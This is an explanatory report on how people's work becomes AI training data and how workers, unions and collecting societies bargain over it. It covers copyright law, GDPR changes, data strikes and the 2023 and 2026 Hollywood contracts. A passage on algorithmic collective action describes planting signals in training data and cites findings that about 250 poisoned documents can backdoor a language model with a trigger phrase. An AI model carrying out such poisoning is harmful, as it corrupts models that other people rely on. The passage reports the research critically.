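# Worker consent and collective bargaining over whose work trains AI models

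## How work becomes training data, and who can refuse

Companies train AI models on text, images, sound, recorded actions and human ratings. A training program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its output fits this training data. Most of the data began as somebody's work, such as a news report, a novel, a studio recording or ratings of a chatbot's answers. The companies seldom asked the people who did that work for permission. Unions, professional bodies and collecting societies (organisations that license works and collect fees for many creators) have since begun to bargain over this use and the automation that follows from it.

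How much workers can obtain depends partly on who has the legal power to refuse. That is often someone other than the person who did the work, and it depends on how the work reaches the model. There are five main routes, and one worker's output can travel by all of them. For example, a staff reporter at an American daily newspaper might cover the county courts, host the paper's podcast, and grade chatbot answers in the evenings for extra money.

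### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most text, nearly all of it written for other purposes. One reporter's articles are a tiny part of that text. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's numbers to reduce that error. After trillions of such steps, the model can continue almost any kind of document, including a court report.

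Post-training uses much less material than pretraining, and developers choose it carefully. People write good answers for the model to imitate, or they compare two answers and mark the better one. A common method uses these comparisons to give each answer a score *r*, assuming that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). It then trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. Developers also write down principles and train the model to follow them. This stage has the most influence on how a model handles a contested question or a request it should decline, and far fewer people contribute to it.

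A chatbot can also fetch a news article when a user asks a question and use it to write the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It involves no training, and European law may treat it differently.

### Five routes, one reporter

The first route is the public web. The reporter's stories are on her newspaper's site, where crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, collect them for pretraining. The newspaper can block the crawlers or signal that it doesn't want them there. The reporter could do both on her own old blog, but she can't on the newspaper's site because she doesn't control the site or the copyright.

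The paper may also sell a developer a licence to its archive, and the licensed text can enter at either stage. Under US copyright law, an article that an employee writes as part of the job is a work made for hire. The law treats the employer as the author, and the employer owns the article from the start unless both sides have signed an agreement to the contrary. So the publisher alone can grant or refuse the licence. The same arrangement exists outside journalism. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), an appeals court opinion, describes editors at the legal publisher Thomson Reuters who write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judgment. The company owns the headnotes, so the editors had no legal say when it trained its own AI search on them and sued a start-up that had used them without permission.

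A freelancer is in a stronger position than a staff writer because she owns the rights to her article until she signs them away. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that publishers had infringed freelancers' copyrights by putting print articles into electronic databases without permission. Publishers responded with contracts that claimed all rights in advance. Under German law, even staff writers formally keep the copyright in their work, while their employers receive rights to use it.

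The podcast opens a third route, through voices and likenesses. The paper owns the recording, but the reporter has some control over the commercial use of her voice under the right of publicity, which varies a good deal by US state. Since 2025, California has refused to enforce certain contract clauses that let a company replace a person's own performance with a digital replica, an AI-made imitation of an identifiable performer. A clause is unenforceable if it is vague about the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union contract that covers replicas. This is probably the closest thing the reporter has to a personal veto, but it applies mainly to imitations of her rather than to training on her voice. Developers pretrain speech models on many voices, and then need only a short additional sample to copy one of them. If they instead create a synthetic performer who resembles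 nobody in particular, the speakers in the training data will find it much harder to object.

Recorded actions are a newer source of training data. The paper's editing software can log each search, keystroke and correction. These logs show a model how to do a job, while finished articles show only the result, so they are useful mostly in post-training, for models that operate a computer. Meta, for example, has recorded its own staff. An American employer may generally record what employees do on its equipment, though a few states require notice, so the reporter can refuse only if she is willing to lose her job. European employers have less freedom. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026), by the Swedish union lawyer Sonia Bastigkeit Ericstam, explains that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to be transparent, to keep to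 a stated purpose and to collect no more data than they need. European data protection authorities also doubt that an employee's consent is usually free, because her employer has power over her.

In the evenings a company pays the reporter to write, label or rate material for training, which makes her a data worker. Most of the material from this fifth route goes into post-training. She can refuse by turning the work down, but once she accepts, the contract will normally transfer all rights to the client. The Thomson Reuters case includes an example of such work, though for a search engine rather than a chatbot. The start-up, Ross Intelligence, hired a contractor whose staff and subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from judgments, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. To save effort, they took many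 of their questions from the headnotes. The editors' work for one company thus reached a rival's AI through a second group of workers.

### Fair use in the United States

Whether anyone can refuse on the first two routes depends on copyright. US law excuses some copying as fair use, and judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. If training is fair use, nobody can refuse it on copyright grounds, and a publisher that sells licences is selling developers something they could have taken for free, apart from access to paywalled pages and freedom from lawsuits.

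American courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated books was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). In September 2026 the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training found for the copyright owner, Thomson Reuters, against Ross. Montgomery-Reeves explains that Ross meant to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used its headnotes for a very similar purpose. But Ross's system returned passages from existing judgments rather than generating text, so it is unclear how far the reasoning applies to chatbots. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning threatens their defense. Authors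 Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the same decision a disservice to fair use. Both groups speak for people who write, so authors may not all want the same thing.

The larger test is a group of about a dozen combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The plaintiffs include the New York Times and the Authors Guild, a writers' association. The companies argue that their models learn from works without reproducing them, while the publishers argue that this is unlicensed copying to make competing products (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The US government has sided with the companies (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft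 Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). Both sides asked Stein in September 2026 to decide without a trial, and he had not ruled as of mid-November. The ruling will affect the reporter, but the right to defend the copyright in her articles belongs to her employer.

### Data mining in the European Union

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including commercial developers, copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis that looks for patterns) if they have lawful access to them. Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", which for online material means a machine-readable signal. The AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations.

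This is an opt-out, so developers may use the work unless someone objects, whereas an opt-in would require them to get permission first. The difference matters most for people who don't respond either way, who are the majority.

The form a refusal must take to be valid is disputed. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) compares the national versions of the rule. Germany recognises a reservation for online works only if it is machine-readable, Poland also asks for metadata, and Slovakia's text doesn't require any particular form. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that a sentence in plain language might be enough. The appeal court called the question disputed in December 2025, and Germany's highest civil court had not decided it by October 2026. The appeal court did accept that an image agency's reservation could count as the photographer's own, so an intermediary can sometimes refuse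 for a creator. It is still unclear whether a web platform's default setting also counts as the creator's decision.

It was also uncertain whether Article 4 covered the training of language models at all. In the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's highest court, a Hungarian web publisher is suing Google over its chatbot Gemini. The court's adviser, Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, treats training as involving acts of copying, so developers need an exception. According to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he finds that the data-mining exception generally supplies one. If the judges agree, the opt-out becomes the main copyright tool for refusing training in Europe. Szpunar's opinion does not bind them, however, and they may not decide the issue. He advised them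 to reject the training questions as hypothetical, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. Any rightholder would find this hard to show, since outsiders can rarely see what a developer has used.

Szpunar took a stricter view of retrieval. A chatbot that fetches a news story may infringe the publisher's rights if it bypasses a paywall, or if its answer repeats the story's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may use the bare facts. The right belongs to press publishers, but the 2019 directive entitles journalists to an appropriate share of what publishers earn from it.

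### Personal data and "legitimate interest"

The GDPR protects information about people, no matter who owns the work it appears in, so it could help a European colleague of the reporter where copyright does not. A company needs a legal basis to process such information. That basis can be consent, or the company's own "legitimate interest" if it outweighs the interests of the people concerned.

The Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that EU governments had agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 on a proposal that would explicitly cover AI. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the new Article 88bis would let companies develop and run AI on personal data under legitimate interest, without consent. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use, and those people could still object. Sensitive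 data such as health records could be present only incidentally, and companies would have to delete any they found or, where that was impossible, keep it out of the model's output. Many developers already rely on legitimate interest, but whether the law allows this is contested.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and talks with governments and the Commission will follow.

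Critics think the text does much more than clarify the law. noyb's *AI* (2026), from the privacy group led by Max Schrems, argues that the text would automatically make nearly any AI use of personal data lawful, and that its safeguards merely repeat existing duties. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), from the teachers' union federation ETUCE, attacked a leaked September draft, partly for dropping the right to object. The October text refers to that right, so that part of the complaint no longer applies. ETUCE's stronger argument still applies. Once legislators have declared AI development a legitimate interest, a regulator may find it hard to conclude in a particular case that a teacher's interest weighs more. If so, the balancing test would remain in the text but have little effect. Whether the text is a clarification or a larger change, nobody would have to ask a worker before using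 her data, so she would have to object afterwards.

### Who may bargain together, and over what

A worker with no legal right to refuse can still try to win one by contract, but she needs to bargain together with other workers. The reporter can do this because she is an employee. US competition law forbids independent businesses to fix prices together, but Congress exempted labour unions, and the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires an employer to bargain with the union that a majority of its workers choose. The union represents a defined group of jobs, called a bargaining unit, and the contract covers only that group.

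Freelancers fall outside the Act. Under competition law, each of them counts as a small business, so a hundred freelance writers who agree on a minimum fee for AI training may be running a cartel. In 1990, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of self-employed lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. Freelancers' associations can still lobby, publish advice on contracts and support lawsuits. The European Commission took a more permissive approach in 2022, when it issued guidelines that let self-employed people bargain collectively over their working conditions if they work alone and their situation resembles that of employees.

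Even employees with a union cannot make their employer bargain over every topic. US labour law divides bargaining topics into mandatory and permissive ones. Wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment" are mandatory, so the employer must negotiate over them in good faith, generally may not impose a change until talks reach a genuine deadlock, and may face a strike over them. The employer can decline to discuss a permissive topic, and the union may not hold up the contract to get it.

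Recording the reporter's keystrokes looks like a mandatory subject of bargaining, since the National Labor Relations Board decided in 1997 that hidden cameras at work were one. It is less clear whether selling the archive is too. A publisher would call the sale a business decision about a product it owns. A union would answer that the sale may finance the reporter's replacement, and that pay and job security are clearly mandatory subjects. Even when a business decision is the employer's alone, the employer must usually bargain over its effects on staff. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* credits unions so far with gains on more clearly mandatory subjects, such as limits on surveillance and protection against displacement.

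### One permission for many

Creators who cannot bargain as employees can use a collective licence. One organisation grants permission on behalf of the many rightsholders who have authorised it, then divides the fees among them. This saves the developer thousands of separate negotiations, but the licence covers only the organisation's members, and a large body of text always includes work by people who belong to no such organisation.

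An extended collective licence applies by law to non-members as well as members, provided the organisation granting it represents enough rightsholders in its field. Non-members usually keep a right to leave. The licence can resemble an opt-in for members, since they chose to join the organisation. Everyone else has only an opt-out, though unlike in an ordinary opt-out, they should be paid if they stay.

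### Legitimacy and representativeness

Arguments about consent often confuse legitimacy with representation. Legitimacy concerns whether those who shape a model's values have a justifiable right to do so, and not only the power. Consent might affect this, much as it affects whether a government has the right to rule. Representation can mean two things. Corpus representativeness is how closely the makers and kinds of work in the training data match a stated population. Opinion representativeness is how closely the model's answers on contested questions match the spread of views in such a population.

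Workers' consent, a representative corpus, and a model whose opinions resemble the nation's can each exist without the others. If a developer signed fair contracts with every newsroom union in the United States and trained only on their members' work, the reporters would have agreed, but the corpus would contain hardly anything written by farmers or cleaners. A developer that took a perfectly balanced sample of the nation's writing without asking anyone would have a corpus that matched the population, but the match would not strengthen its claim to legitimacy. It also would not guarantee that the model's opinions resembled the nation's, because a few hundred raters in post-training could still move its answers far from the text it was first trained on.

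## Economic theory: bargaining over data alone and together

If the reporter from the last section blocked crawlers from her old blog, no developer would notice. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar argue in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) that a person who threatens to withhold her data has effectively no bargaining power, because a few data points hardly change how well the finished model performs. Training data brings diminishing returns. The first million articles improve a model much more than the next million do, so a developer who already has most of the web would pay almost nothing for one more blog. Every other blogger is in the same position, even though the developer could not build the model without many of their blogs.

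### Selling something that is cheap to copy

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has seen it, and by then he already has it. Copying also costs almost nothing, so competing sellers can undercut each other until the price is near zero, even if the information took months to produce. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) lists the usual remedies, which include copyright, secrecy, public funding and monopoly. A newspaper relies mostly on copyright and a paywall, and if AI training is fair use, only the paywall helps.

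Arrow's problem is severe for data, because anyone who can inspect a dataset can copy it perfectly. Even after inspecting it, a buyer may not know whether the seller holds the rights. These obstacles favour large intermediaries, and individual creators are usually too small for AI labs to deal with. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, examined 24 major deals and found that only 7 paid the people who created the material.

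### Two people and one platform

Overlap between people's data lowers the price further. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys personal data from users who value their privacy. When one user sells, the platform also learns about people who resemble her. They then have less privacy to protect, so they will sell for less.

Take two users, and suppose the platform wants to guess some trait of each, such as how much she would pay for a service. Each trait has a variance of 1, so without any data the platform's expected squared error about each user is 1. A user's data measure her trait with some noise, also of variance 1, and the two traits have correlation ρ. If only the first user sells, the platform's error about her falls by 1/2. Its error about the second user falls by ρ²/2, although she has sold nothing. If the second user then sells too,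 the error about her falls by only a further

(2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²)).

The lowest price she will accept is this quantity multiplied by *v*, the value she places on one unit of privacy.

Suppose that removing one unit of error is worth $100 to the platform, and that each user would pay $200 to prevent it. (The dollar figures are invented, but the formula is from the paper.) If the traits are unrelated, a user wants $100 for data worth $50 to the platform, so there is no sale, which is the efficient outcome. If ρ is 0.9 and the other user sells, that sale costs her $81 of privacy, and selling her own data costs her only $44 more. The platform can therefore offer each of them $44. It pays $89 in total for knowledge worth $125, and each user ends up $81 worse off than if neither had sold.

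If each user trusted the other to refuse, neither would accept $44. The platform would have to offer one of them $100 to sell alone, and the information it gained would be worth only about $90. So at $44, two outcomes are stable: both users sell, or both refuse. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets the outcome it prefers, in which both sell. A union could help the users coordinate on refusing.

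Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms still leaves data prices too low and may reduce welfare further. They propose a mediator who would transform each person's data to remove what it reveals about others. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) identifies a similar gap between private and social value, since a platform does not have to compensate a consumer for the effects of her data on other people.

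The economic model is about privacy, and the reporter's published articles are not private, but its reasoning about overlapping data still applies. If a rival paper covers the same courtroom and licenses its coverage, a developer will pay less for hers. She also faces harm, though of a different kind. An AI model that can write court reports threatens her job whether or not it learned from her articles, so if she alone refuses, she loses the fee and gains very little protection.

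### Ten groups, any six of which will do

Suppose ten groups of writers hold interchangeable text, and a developer needs the text of any six. If one group refuses, the developer buys from six of the other nine. It can still buy from six groups after four refusals, but a fifth leaves only five groups and the project stops.

Suppose the project is worth $60 million to the developer, which needs data from only one of the five groups. If the groups negotiate separately, each would rather accept a small fee than sell nothing, so the price falls towards the cost of sending a file. If they negotiate together, they can ask for a large part of the $60 million, because the developer cannot proceed without data from at least one of them.

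An alliance of five is fragile, however, because the developer needs only one member to defect. An alliance of seven can survive two defections, and one of all ten can survive five. This is one reason unions try to recruit well beyond the minimum they need to stop production.

Needing more groups can make bargaining harder. If the developer needed all ten, any one group could block the project unless it got most of the $60 million. Economists call this the holdout problem. If several groups tried this, their demands would total more than the project was worth, and nobody would be paid.

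Real training data has no such sharp threshold. A developer with less text gets a somewhat worse model, and it will pay no more for the missing text than the difference in quality is worth. An alliance of writers therefore has to be large enough, or its material distinctive enough, for the developer to notice the loss.

### Data as labour, and data strikes

In 2018 Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and four co-authors, including the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, proposed treating data as labour. Technology companies tend to treat it as a by-product of people using their services. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) summarises the data-as-labour view: people who generate data are working, so companies owe them some kind of payment. Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner had called for "data unions" to negotiate for the people who generate data.

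The proposal is most novel for people who click, rate and post without thinking of it as work. The reporter already knows that reporting is work, but her employer has paid her for it once and owns the result, so calling it labour does not by itself give her a claim to a second payment.

If data is labour, the people who produce it can strike. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) distinguishes this from a boycott, in which customers stop using a service altogether. Data strikers may keep using the service, but they delete or withhold the data it learns from. Vincent and colleagues simulated strikes against recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, by training them without the strikers' data. A moderately sized strike lowered accuracy to about that of the best systems of 1999.

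Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* estimated that a strike against Netflix would need 30% of its users, or about 55 million people. Surveys cited by Vincent and colleagues found that 28% to 35% of consumers in Europe and the US had at some point boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. That makes 30% imaginable, but those people acted at different times and against many different companies.

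Recommender systems are also unusually vulnerable to strikes. Part of the damage in the simulations came from the strikers' own recommendations, which got worse because the system no longer had data on their tastes. A language model does not need a writer's articles to answer that writer's questions, so a writers' strike would not have this effect. Only experiments on language models, which a later section describes, can show how much withholding text affects them.

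*Data Leverage* also considers a gentler tactic, in which people give their data to a competitor of the company they want to influence. Because of diminishing returns, a small developer can gain a lot from data that would make little difference to a large one. A newsroom union might therefore prefer to see the archive licensed to a smaller developer, if it had any say. The smaller developer may still lack the money to become a serious rival.

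### How a small group can change what a model learns

A group too small to harm a model by withholding data may still be able to influence it by changing the data they supply. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies a company that trains a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. Each person supplies one data point with features, such as the text of a résumé, and a label, such as a skill. A fraction α of these people form a collective. Each member adds an agreed signal to her features, perhaps an unusual character, and changes her label to a chosen target. The collective's success is the probability that the trained model assigns the target label when it encounters the signal.

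If the company's classifier is the best possible one for the data it receives, then

success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ.

Here ξ is the share of the original data that already contains the signal. Δ measures how much less likely the target label can be than the most likely label in original data containing the signal, and is at most 1. In the worst case, Δ = 1, if the signal occurs in one of every 10,000 data points, a collective of 0.1% of contributors succeeds at least 90% of the time. If the signal occurs in 1% of the data, the formula guarantees that success rate only for a collective of at least about 9%.

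The experiments fitted the theory well. Hardt and colleagues used a small language model to tag almost 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers with skills. The collective achieved near-perfect success by altering fewer than a hundred résumés, but needed a few hundred when members could change only the text and not the labels.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The members must coordinate perfectly, and the company must not find and remove the altered data. The simple formula also requires an optimal classifier. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) points out an error in the original proof for imperfect classifiers, and Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of their analysis in 2024.

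Later research relaxed some of these assumptions. Gauthier and his co-authors found that a collective's absolute size matters as well as its share, because members pool their data to work out the best strategy. *Sync or Sink* (2025) extends the theory to imperfect coordination. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives guarantees that a group can calculate with only partial knowledge of what other groups are doing. In the language-classification and recommendation experiments of *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a collective's success could fall from nearly 100% on its own to nearly 25% when a second collective was active.

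These studies mostly concern classifiers and recommender systems, but some evidence covers models that generate text. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. The number was roughly the same for models of very different sizes, so the required share of the training data shrank as the dataset grew.

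None of this gives a small group much influence over a model's values. The method works best with a signal that almost nobody else uses. A contested question such as immigration or abortion appears all over the training data, so ξ is large and the formula does not guarantee that a small group will have any effect. Post-training may be different, because far fewer people contribute to it.

Planting a signal is not an obvious bargaining tool either. To win a concession, the collective would have to reveal that it had altered the data, and the company could then look for the altered items and delete them. The tactic would then become an ordinary data strike, as Vincent and colleagues note of data poisoning in general. Planting a signal may also be illegal, and it can harm other people who rely on the model.

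### Coalitions of producers

Vincent, Prewitt and Li think open negotiation is better. They want journalists, researchers, artists and others to form joint ventures that would bargain with AI companies over payment, reporting and permitted uses. They also want competition authorities to declare such ventures legal.

Vincent and colleagues mainly argue that AI will concentrate power. Extracting value from public information used to take time and skill, which gave its producers some protection. As AI makes this work easy, in their view, the benefits will go to whoever has the most capital to act on what the information reveals. Investors will then have reason to pool their money and hand control to a few decision-makers, whose profits will attract more money. At the extreme, a few actors, or even one, would control most of the economy's wealth and information, an outcome they call a "capital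 singularity". They also consider this a safety risk, because the winner would have had to set caution aside to get there. Collective bargaining would slow the process by leaving information with trusted representatives, who could set conditions for its release.

The first part of this argument is plausible and follows from Arrow. The feedback loop is much more speculative. The paper acknowledges that whether larger pools of capital earn higher returns has been an open empirical question, and it offers no new data for its argument that with AI they will. Bargaining could also strengthen the largest developers, since they can most easily afford licence fees. As a partial answer, the paper suggests letting everyone except market leaders use some of the material freely.

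A more immediate problem for the reporter is that a joint venture of news organisations would probably consist of publishers, because they own the articles. The venture might win a good price without any of the money reaching her, as in most of the deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined. She would still need a union to bargain with her own employer.

### A public data trust

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar propose that the state create a national data trust, run by a board that represents the public. The trust would collect web text and human ratings and license them to commercial developers for a share of revenue. The money would fund support for people whose work AI displaces, such as grants for artists.

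A trust could not bargain if developers collected the same text themselves. Chan and colleagues think a ban on scraping is infeasible, so they look for ways to check that a developer has used only the trust's data. One is to hide secret pairs of inputs and outputs in the data, much like the signal that Hardt's collective plants. A model would reproduce these pairs only if it had trained on them. Another is to have the developer save copies of the model during training, so that inspectors can repeat some of the steps. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether a reliable hidden signature exists, that the checks would be expensive, and that they have no good way to monitor small teams.

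Unlike a union, the trust could operate without workers' consent, because one option is for the government to require companies to transfer their users' data into it. A public body would then set the terms for everyone, including people who would rather have refused. That may be defensible if the body is democratic, but its authority would come from the state rather than the workers. The paper also raises the concern that AI companies or the government of the day might capture the board.

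### Substitutes, finished models and free riders

All of these plans depend on developers lacking a good substitute. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that free public datasets already hold prices down. Synthetic data, which models generate, can do the same. In the ten-group example, if the developer can generate the equivalent of two groups' text, it needs text from only four groups, so seven must refuse to stop it. Chan and his co-authors anticipated this in 2023 and concluded that a trust should start early, before human data lost its value.

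Oderinwale and Kazlauskas still consider synthetic data an incomplete substitute, especially for unusual cases and new subjects. For example, a model can generate plausible court reports but cannot accurately report what a witness said this morning without a source. So the objection weakens the bargaining position of people who supply ordinary prose much more than that of people who supply new facts or rare expertise.

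A strike also comes too late to affect models that have already been trained, because deleting an article from a dataset does not remove what a model learned from it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete facial recognition models along with the photos used to train them, but *Data Leverage* says strikers would need such enforcement and cannot count on it. Writers therefore have more leverage over the next model than over the current one, and a group that produces new work every day is in a stronger position than one with only an archive.

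If a strike wins limits on how companies use AI, writers who kept selling throughout will benefit too, so everyone is tempted to free ride and let others strike. The economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous, and *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) notes that it also arises in algorithmic collective action. Small groups of similar people handle it best, according to work by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom that *Sync or Sink* cites. But small groups are also the easiest for a developer to replace.

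Union contracts and extended collective licences limit free riding, because they also cover people who never joined. They reduce the holdout problem too, since one dissenter cannot block the deal, but this weakens individual consent.

An alliance that overcomes these obstacles might become too powerful. In a footnote, Vincent and colleagues warn that collective action could create "labor cartel" conditions that are also unhealthy for markets. Competition law exists partly to prevent such conditions, so they want regulators to provide a safe harbour. A safe harbour based on an alliance's size would be hard to design, because in the ten-group example four groups acting together have no bargaining power, while five can halt the project or demand nearly everything it is worth. A regulator would have to examine the terms the alliance demanded instead.

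## What writers, performers and musicians have obtained in contracts

Unionised film and television workers in the US come closer than most workers to the large alliance that the economic theory favours. The big studios hire nearly all their writers, actors and directors under union contracts, and in 2023 strikes by two of the unions stopped most scripted production for months. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents screenwriters, the Directors Guild of America (DGA) represents directors, and SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 actors, singers, broadcasters and other performers. Each union negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming services.

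Neither writers nor actors in film and television have a contractual veto over AI training, though one would expect them to be among the workers most able to win one. They have won far more control over digital replicas than over training.

### Screenwriters: from a reserved objection to a notice

When the Guild opened talks in the spring of 2023, it proposed to bar studios from training AI on its members' scripts. The studios rejected this and offered an annual meeting about technology. The writers then struck for 148 days. The contract that ended the strike mostly addresses a more immediate fear, described in *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), that studios would generate a first draft with AI and hire a writer only to revise it, for substantially less money. Under the contract, AI text cannot count as source material or reduce a writer's credit. A studio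 must disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer, and it cannot require the writer to use AI.

The Guild kept only the right to object to AI training. Coyle (2023), in *Hollywood screenwriters’ deal hints at future labor battles*, reports that nothing in the contract stops studios from training AI on scripts they own, though writers may still assert that such training exploits their work. This has some value, because a studio cannot later argue that the Guild gave up the objection by signing. But it gives writers no new rights, and a writer has very few existing rights in a script that is a work made for hire.

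The memorandum of agreement for the 2026 contract, WGA (2026), adds a requirement that a studio notify the Guild in writing when it licenses scripts for compensation to a "non-affiliated third party" to train a "public-facing commercially available" generative system that will create new outputs. The Guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

Each of those conditions excludes some uses of scripts for training. A studio that sells OpenAI a licence to train a public chatbot on the scripts of a hospital drama must notify the Guild. It doesn't have to notify the Guild if it trains its own private model on them to outline new episodes, because it has licensed nothing. A sister company's model is exempt too, which matters for Amazon, since it owns a film studio and also develops AI models. If a developer copied the scripts from the web without permission,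 the studio has no licence to report.

The Guild may also learn of a deal only after both companies have signed it, because the duty to give notice arises when a studio "grants" a licence and the clause requires no advance warning. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reported that the Guild would be able to negotiate compensation at the meeting. The WGA's own summary mentions only a "discussion", which the studio has to attend without any obligation to pay.

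The same paragraph of the contract also preserves both sides' rights under the National Labor Relations Act, so the Guild could argue that a share of licence fees is a form of wages and that the studio must bargain over it. Nobody has tested that argument, and the Guild would have to make it without threatening to strike, because union contracts normally prohibit strikes while they are in force.

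The Guild wanted writers to be paid for training licences. People with knowledge of the talks told TheWrap that the studios refused to set any compensation because none of them was about to launch a licensing partnership. Disney's partnership with OpenAI had recently ended when OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora. The studios' reason is odd, because a payment clause would have cost them nothing if no licences were coming. Presumably they thought licences might come later, or didn't want to set a precedent. They had also called the subject premature in 2023 and, Coyle reports, preferred to wait until 2026. The new contract runs until May 2030.

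Money for health insurance probably mattered as well. The Guild's health plan had lost $122 million of its reserves in two years, and the studios offered a record $280 million in new contributions. The two sides settled within three weeks. A union with a failing health plan has good reason to use its bargaining power on health funding rather than on a licence fee that no studio yet owes.

### Actors: consent to a replica

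Actors also struck in 2023, and many wanted their union, SAG-AFTRA, to ban training. The union said in its *FAQs on AI* that it could not have won a ban in that round and that no other Hollywood guild had obtained a consent requirement for training either. It promised to return to the subject if the courts and the Copyright Office found that training requires consent.

The actors' union won a consent requirement for digital replicas. A producer must normally give an actor 48 hours' notice before scanning her and describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms. She must sign or initial her consent separately, so a producer can no longer hide it in the small print. The producer generally has to ask again before using the replica in another film or in a different way.

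The union acknowledges that, despite this right, a producer can still refuse to hire an actor who won't be scanned. A star can probably refuse and keep the part, but an easily replaced background actor has to choose between being scanned and losing the job. Background actors now know more about what they are agreeing to than they did before 2023, but they aren't much freer to refuse.

The 2026 contract closes several gaps in these rules. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the main changes:

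- Producers can now build a replica from ordinary footage, without a scan. Such replicas receive the same protection as scanned ones.
- A producer may alter a performance digitally without new consent if the result stays within how the scene was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". Only a script that the actor had received by the last day she performed the scene now counts, so a producer can't rewrite the scene afterwards and rely on the new version.
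- An actor who supplies a replica of her own must receive at least a day performer's rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would earn them.
- Producers must limit access to stored replicas. They also remain responsible for how a buyer uses one, unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same rules.
- During a strike, producers cannot use a replica if its use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work.

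The strike rule protects the whole union's bargaining power, because otherwise a studio could finish its films with replicas in place of the strikers.

The actors' clause on training is nearly the same as the writers'. A producer who sells an outside company a licence to train a public, commercial system on union performances must notify SAG-AFTRA and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence and any payment. The producer has no duty to bargain over the licence. That stronger duty applies only to synthetic performers.

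### "Significant additional value"

Synthetic performers became a public issue because of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" whose creators promoted her as talent for hire. The 2026 contract defines a synthetic performer as an AI-made asset in a role that no human has been hired to play. To meet the definition, the asset must also give a clear impression of being a real person, not resemble an identifiable one, and not be voiced by a human.

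Producers declare in the contract that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show that it adds this value over both a live actor and a digital replica. If a stunt is too dangerous for a human, for example, the union can ask why producers can't use a replica of a stunt performer. A replica can do almost everything that a synthetic performer can, but producers need a real person's consent to use one and must pay that person.

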